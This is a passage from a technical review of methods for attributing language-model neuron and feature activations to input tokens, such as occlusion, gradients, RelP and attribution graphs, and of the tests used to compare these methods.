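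Llama's MLP blocks also multiply pairs of values, and gradient times input counts each product twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, it gives each factor a score of 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradient at each of these products, so each factor gets 6. The scores then add up to the value being explained, as they do with integrated gradients. RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

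One neuron's influence on another is scored by multiplying the first neuron's activation by the derivative of the second neuron's activation with respect to the first's. Most of the tests, however, measure the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen with RelP almost completely reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb form.

Because RelP fixes the attention weights, its scores can differ from the effect of deleting a token. In the earlier example of an attention head that reads two copies of a word, each copy scores 0.4 with the weights fixed, although deleting one lowers the head's output by only 0.13. RelP measures how much each copy contributed to the output, while occlusion measures how much the output would change without it. RelP also gives no credit to a token that matters only because it draws a head's attention towards or away from other tokens.

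In a second paper, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the method directly to this kind of attribution. They compute gradient times input for every token in the prompt, based on a neuron's activation at one position, with the same parts held constant. They tested 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the 20 texts that most activated each neuron out of 1,000 web documents cut to 128 tokens.

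The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended more on distant tokens, which fits Foote and colleagues' finding from truncated texts. In these layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-text marker. Arora and colleagues suspect this is related to attention sinks and leave the marker out of their scores.

*ADAG* also gives these scores to a language model, which describes the tokens that influence a group of neurons. A second model then predicts the scores from the description. For eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, the predicted and true scores had an average correlation of 0.774, compared with 0.779 when a human expert wrote the descriptions.

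### Features as targets

An attribution graph applies the same idea to features. It links a prompt's tokens to the features they activate, those features to later ones, and the last features to the output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open-source version of a method from researchers at Anthropic. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

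With the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, each feature's pre-activation is a linear function of the token embeddings, the earlier features and the transcoders' errors. One backward pass from the pre-activation therefore gives the exact contribution of each of these inputs, but only for this frozen version of the model. Hanna and colleagues note that attribution graphs often miss features that matter because they influence attention.

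A link in the graph also measures only a direct effect, while an occlusion score covers every route from the token to the unit. Suppose "river" activates a feature for waterways, which activates the feature for banks beside water. The direct link from "river" to the second feature may be zero, even though removing "river" turns that feature off. Estimating the token's full influence requires following the paths through the features in between.

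Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, go from features to tokens without a graph. They work with a model that classifies patients by the stage of Alzheimer's disease and start with scores ψᵢ for how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder matters to the diagnosis. The chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, then carries these scores back to the input:

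Φₖ = Σ ψᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂eₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, eₖ is number k in the input embeddings, and the sum runs over the features. Setting ψ to 1 for one feature and 0 for all the others gives the plain gradient of that feature. The autoencoder that worked best for them uses TopK, so the formula gives no credit to features just below the cutoff, including any that would become active if a token were missing.

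## Tests of which method names the right tokens

Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients can each rank a different token first for the same unit on the same prompt. To compare the methods, researchers usually remove the tokens that each one ranks highest and measure how much the result changes. This test inherently favours occlusion, and most published versions measure the model's output rather than the activation of a neuron or feature.

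### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only those

To run the removal test on a unit, the investigator ranks the context tokens by score, removes the k highest together in a single run, and reads the activation at the target again:

drop(k) = a(t, x) − a(t, x without the top k).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same test to a model's outputs. Their top-k drop measures how much the log probability of the model's response falls when the k highest-scoring parts of the prompt are removed. A larger drop counts in the attribution method's favour.

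The retention test keeps the top k tokens and removes the rest of the context. The activation should now stay high. Because a unit may be partly active with no context at all, it helps to put the result on a scale from 0 (no context) to 1 (full context):

retained(k) = [a(top k only) − a(no context)] / [a(full context) − a(no context)].

Suppose the unit in the worked example has an activation of 4.0 on the full prompt, 0.2 on "except" alone, and 2.9 when "Everyone" is the only context kept. Then keeping "Everyone" preserves 2.7/3.8, or 71 percent, of the activation the context adds.

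Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trace these tests to DeYoung and colleagues (2020), who called the two properties comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, because removing any ten tokens from a prompt is likely to disturb the model.

### Why occlusion wins with one token

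When k is 1 and the replacement is the same in scoring and testing, the drop is the occlusion score of the token that a method ranked first. Occlusion ranks tokens by this score, so no other method can get a larger drop. In the worked example, occlusion ranks "Everyone" first and gets a drop of 3.2, while a method that ranked "came" first would get 1.0. Occlusion would get the larger drop even if most of the 3.2 came from disturbing an attention sink rather than from losing the word's meaning.

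The retention test also has a guaranteed winner at k = 1, which is to score each token by keeping it alone.

With larger k, the outcome depends on how the tokens combine. If each token contributes a fixed amount to the activation regardless of the others, occlusion's order produces the largest possible drop at every k. If tokens duplicate one another, occlusion can lose. Take a unit that computes 3 · min(1, A + B) + C, where each letter is 1 if that token is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the activation is 4. Occlusion scores A and B at 0 and C at 1, and so does gradient times input. Integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline, gives 1.5 each to A and B and 1 to C. If A comes before B whenever they tie, the tests give these results:

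| Test | Occlusion (C, A, B) | Integrated gradients (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop without the top 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop without the top 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation with only the top 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation with only the top 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each method wins two of the four tests, so a paper that reported only one of these rows could make either method look better.

### Replies to the charge of circularity

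One reply is to accept this objection and treat removal as the standard. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a token's influence as the effect of removing it, so every other method is an attempt to estimate that effect with less computation. The test can then fairly compare gradients with attention weights, but occlusion wins at k = 1 by definition. This reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that removal measures the right thing.

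Another reply is to test predictions about combinations of tokens that occlusion never tried. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score for this. They remove many random sets of tokens, predict each result by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. Over the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, the correlation is 0.57 for occlusion and 0.81 for integrated gradients, so this test doesn't automatically favor occlusion. It does favor methods fitted to random removals, because they have learned from the same kind of run that the test uses.

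The investigator can also use different replacements for scoring and testing, for example by scoring tokens with padding and testing the ranking with plausible words. If a token scored highly only because the unit responds unusually to padding, replacing it with a plausible word should have little effect. The test can also use different texts, as Neuron to Graph does when it predicts a neuron's activations on held-out examples.

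### Comparisons on model outputs

An early comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), tested attribution methods on three tasks and three model architectures. Gradient-based methods did best across tasks and architectures, which Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), gives as the main finding. The study rated methods on several properties besides faithfulness to the model, and also compared their scores with the words that human annotators had marked. A good overall result is therefore only weak evidence that a method would find the tokens behind one neuron's activation.

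Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used Gemma-2b, a small left-to-right model, and changed the replacement as described above. They had the model label a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, and used each attribution method to rank the tokens by how much they contributed to its choosing that label over the runner-up. They then masked the top 10 percent of tokens and had a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with words that suited the other label. If Gemma's label didn't change, they masked another 10 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. A method did well if the editor could change the label by rewriting few tokens.

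The tests used 200 texts from each of three datasets, which contained short film reviews, long film reviews and news articles sorted by topic. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest of the three editors. Lower percentages are better. "Fine-tuned" refers to Gemma after further training on the task, and "general" refers to the publicly released version that follows instructions.

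| Method | Short reviews, fine-tuned | Long reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Short reviews, general | Long reviews, general | News, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient (sum of absolute values) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
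| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Occlusion did respectably even though it scored tokens by setting them to zero, while the test replaced them with new words. On the fine-tuned model, it came close behind the gradient's length for film reviews and slightly ahead of it for news. This is some evidence that occlusion's rankings reflect more than the choice of replacement, at least for model outputs.

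The gradient's length may have done well because it measures how sensitive the output is to a change in any direction, and the editor in this test was free to write any word. Occlusion measures the effect of one specific change. Integrated gradients did no better than random on short reviews with the fine-tuned model, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged only five gradients per text, and averaging more might have improved the result.

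On the general model, the methods were much closer to random, and for news none consistently beat random order across the three editors. This is discouraging for anyone studying units in models as released, but the test still measured a label rather than a unit's activation. A method might find the tokens behind a simple neuron more easily than those behind a classification that depends on the whole text.

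Unnatural inputs also caused the most trouble on the general model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered review as unusual if it was more surprising to the model than 99 percent of the original reviews. With mask tokens, over 93 percent of altered reviews were unusual. Blocking attention to the chosen tokens made 63 to 81 percent unusual, depending on the attribution method. The figure was under 3 percent with the two smaller editors, and also under 3 percent on the fine-tuned model with every replacement. A removal test with mask tokens on an off-the-shelf model may therefore measure mainly how the model responds to strange text.

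Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may change the label by exploiting a shortcut that the model relies on. A version for single units would need a different goal, because a neuron has no runner-up label to steer towards. The editor could instead fill the gaps with ordinary, plausible words, and the investigator could count how many top tokens it has to rewrite before the activation falls below half.

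Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same operation, removal, to train and test their attention-based method. They trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. They compared it with other methods on three models and 400 examples from each of six datasets, using the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. It consistently beat the gradient's length and a plain average of the attention weights. It did about as well as fitting a new linear model to each prompt with a substantial number of removals.

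Both the training and the test removed text by blocking attention to it, so the method learned to predict the same quantity it was judged on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that removal is their standard for both. The gradient had no such training, so its worse result is less informative. The experiment left out ordinary occlusion, which removes one part at a time, so it doesn't compare ordinary occlusion with gradients even for outputs.

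A separate experiment gives more independent support because it measures whether the model's answers are correct, which the method's training did not optimise. The training optimised only predictions about the model's original response. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, and the answer requires information from two of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that their method scored highest and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when a linear model fitted to 32 removals chose the passages. However, a passage that helps the model answer correctly may not have influenced its original response.

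### Comparisons on internal components

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compare methods for finding which components inside a model produced its output, whereas token attribution finds which input tokens activated a component. A component may be an attention head, a whole MLP block, a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder feature. They use a form of retention test, in which they keep the top-ranked components and give all the others the values they take on a second prompt with a different answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains.

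Their own method learns the ranking by training on this task. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the top k components, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. The method is named after Russian dolls because the components kept at a small k are also kept at a larger one.

The main comparison covers 12 combinations of model and task, with attention heads and MLP blocks as components. The first column below shows how far each method fell short of the learned ranking on the main measure, the retained preference averaged over many values of k. The second shows a score that gives more weight to small sets of components. The learned ranking got 0.48 on this score.

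| Method | Shortfall on main measure (lower is better) | Small-set score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| Restoring one component at a time | 1.78 | 0.06 |

Replacing one component at a time, the counterpart of occlusion, did far better than gradient times input and slightly worse than integrated gradients. This would be expected if some components duplicate others, as A and B do in the toy unit. Restoring one component at a time, with all the others replaced, did no better than a random order, which had a shortfall of 1.79. Most components probably have little effect on the answer unless others are working too. If tokens behave similarly, keeping one context token and removing the rest will often be a poor way to find which tokens matter.

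The main measure can exceed 1, because removing components that oppose the answer raises the model's preference for it above the intact model's. With neurons as components, the learned ranking scored 7.66 on one subject–verb agreement task. Retention tests on tokens have the same flaw, since keeping the tokens that excite a unit and removing those that suppress it can raise the activation above its original value. A high retention score then partly reflects how well a method finds suppressors.

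Arora and colleagues compared gradient methods and learned rankings for neurons and features in Llama 3.1 8B, but left out one-at-a-time replacement, which needs a separate run for every component. On an addition task, integrated gradients had a small-set score of 0.51 for neurons and 0.46 for features, compared with 0.46 and 0.36 for the learned ranking and 0.27 and 0.24 for gradient times input. However, the learned ranking was well ahead on the main measure.

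A method trained on the quantity that the test measures can be criticised as circular, just as occlusion can. Arora and colleagues test on prompts that they did not use for training, so the ranking at least has to generalise. They also defend direct training by citing a theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) about methods, such as integrated gradients, that have the completeness property and are linear. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each. According to the theorem, methods with both properties can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input.

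These comparisons don't show whether occlusion or gradients better identify the tokens that activate a neuron or feature, because none of them ranks tokens by their effect on one. Atanasova and colleagues, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute outputs to tokens, while *Matryoshka Attribution* attributes outputs to units.

### Units with a known rule

A fairer test would use units whose rule the investigator knows in advance, so that the investigator can tell which tokens matter without removing any. For example, the investigator could train a small language model with an extra penalty that pushes one neuron to activate at "except" when "Everyone" or "Nobody" occurs earlier in the sentence, and to stay off otherwise. Each attribution method would then rank the tokens in new sentences, and its score would be how often it ranked the rule's tokens first. If one token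 out of 20 matters, a random ranking puts it first 5 percent of the time.

The investigator could instead leave the model unchanged and train only a new feature, a direction in one of GPT-2's layers with a bias and a ReLU, to follow the same rule. This would work only if the layer already carries the necessary information, but the attention and MLP blocks between the input tokens and the feature would be those of a real language model.

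In either case, the unit may learn a different rule that also fits the training sentences. If "Everyone" always came first in those sentences, the neuron might respond to any pronoun at the start of a sentence. Before comparing methods, the investigator should test the unit on sentences that distinguish the two rules, such as "In the office everyone came except" and "Somebody in the office came except".

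Units that researchers have already explained are a poorer substitute. Foote and colleagues used truncation and padding to establish that their neuron depends on "idae", so a test on that neuron would favor occlusion with padding. *Matryoshka Attribution* includes arithmetic tasks for which earlier work had identified the important neurons, but that work also relied on interventions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for testing attribution methods on text classifiers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite it to support the point that whether an explanation can be trusted depends on the task and the model. A result from one planted unit may also be specific to its task and model.

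The investigator also has to decide in advance which tokens count as right answers. If a sentence contains both "Everyone" and "Nobody", either word is enough to activate the unit, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Those scores are correct if the answer key lists necessary tokens and wrong if it lists every token that the rule mentions. Sentences with only one of the two words avoid the problem.

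The choice of rules can also determine which method scores best. Integrated gradients would have the advantage on sentences where several tokens are each enough to activate the unit, and occlusion on sentences where one token keeps the unit switched off. Nobody knows how common each pattern is among real neurons and features, so reporting the results for each rule separately would be better than averaging them.
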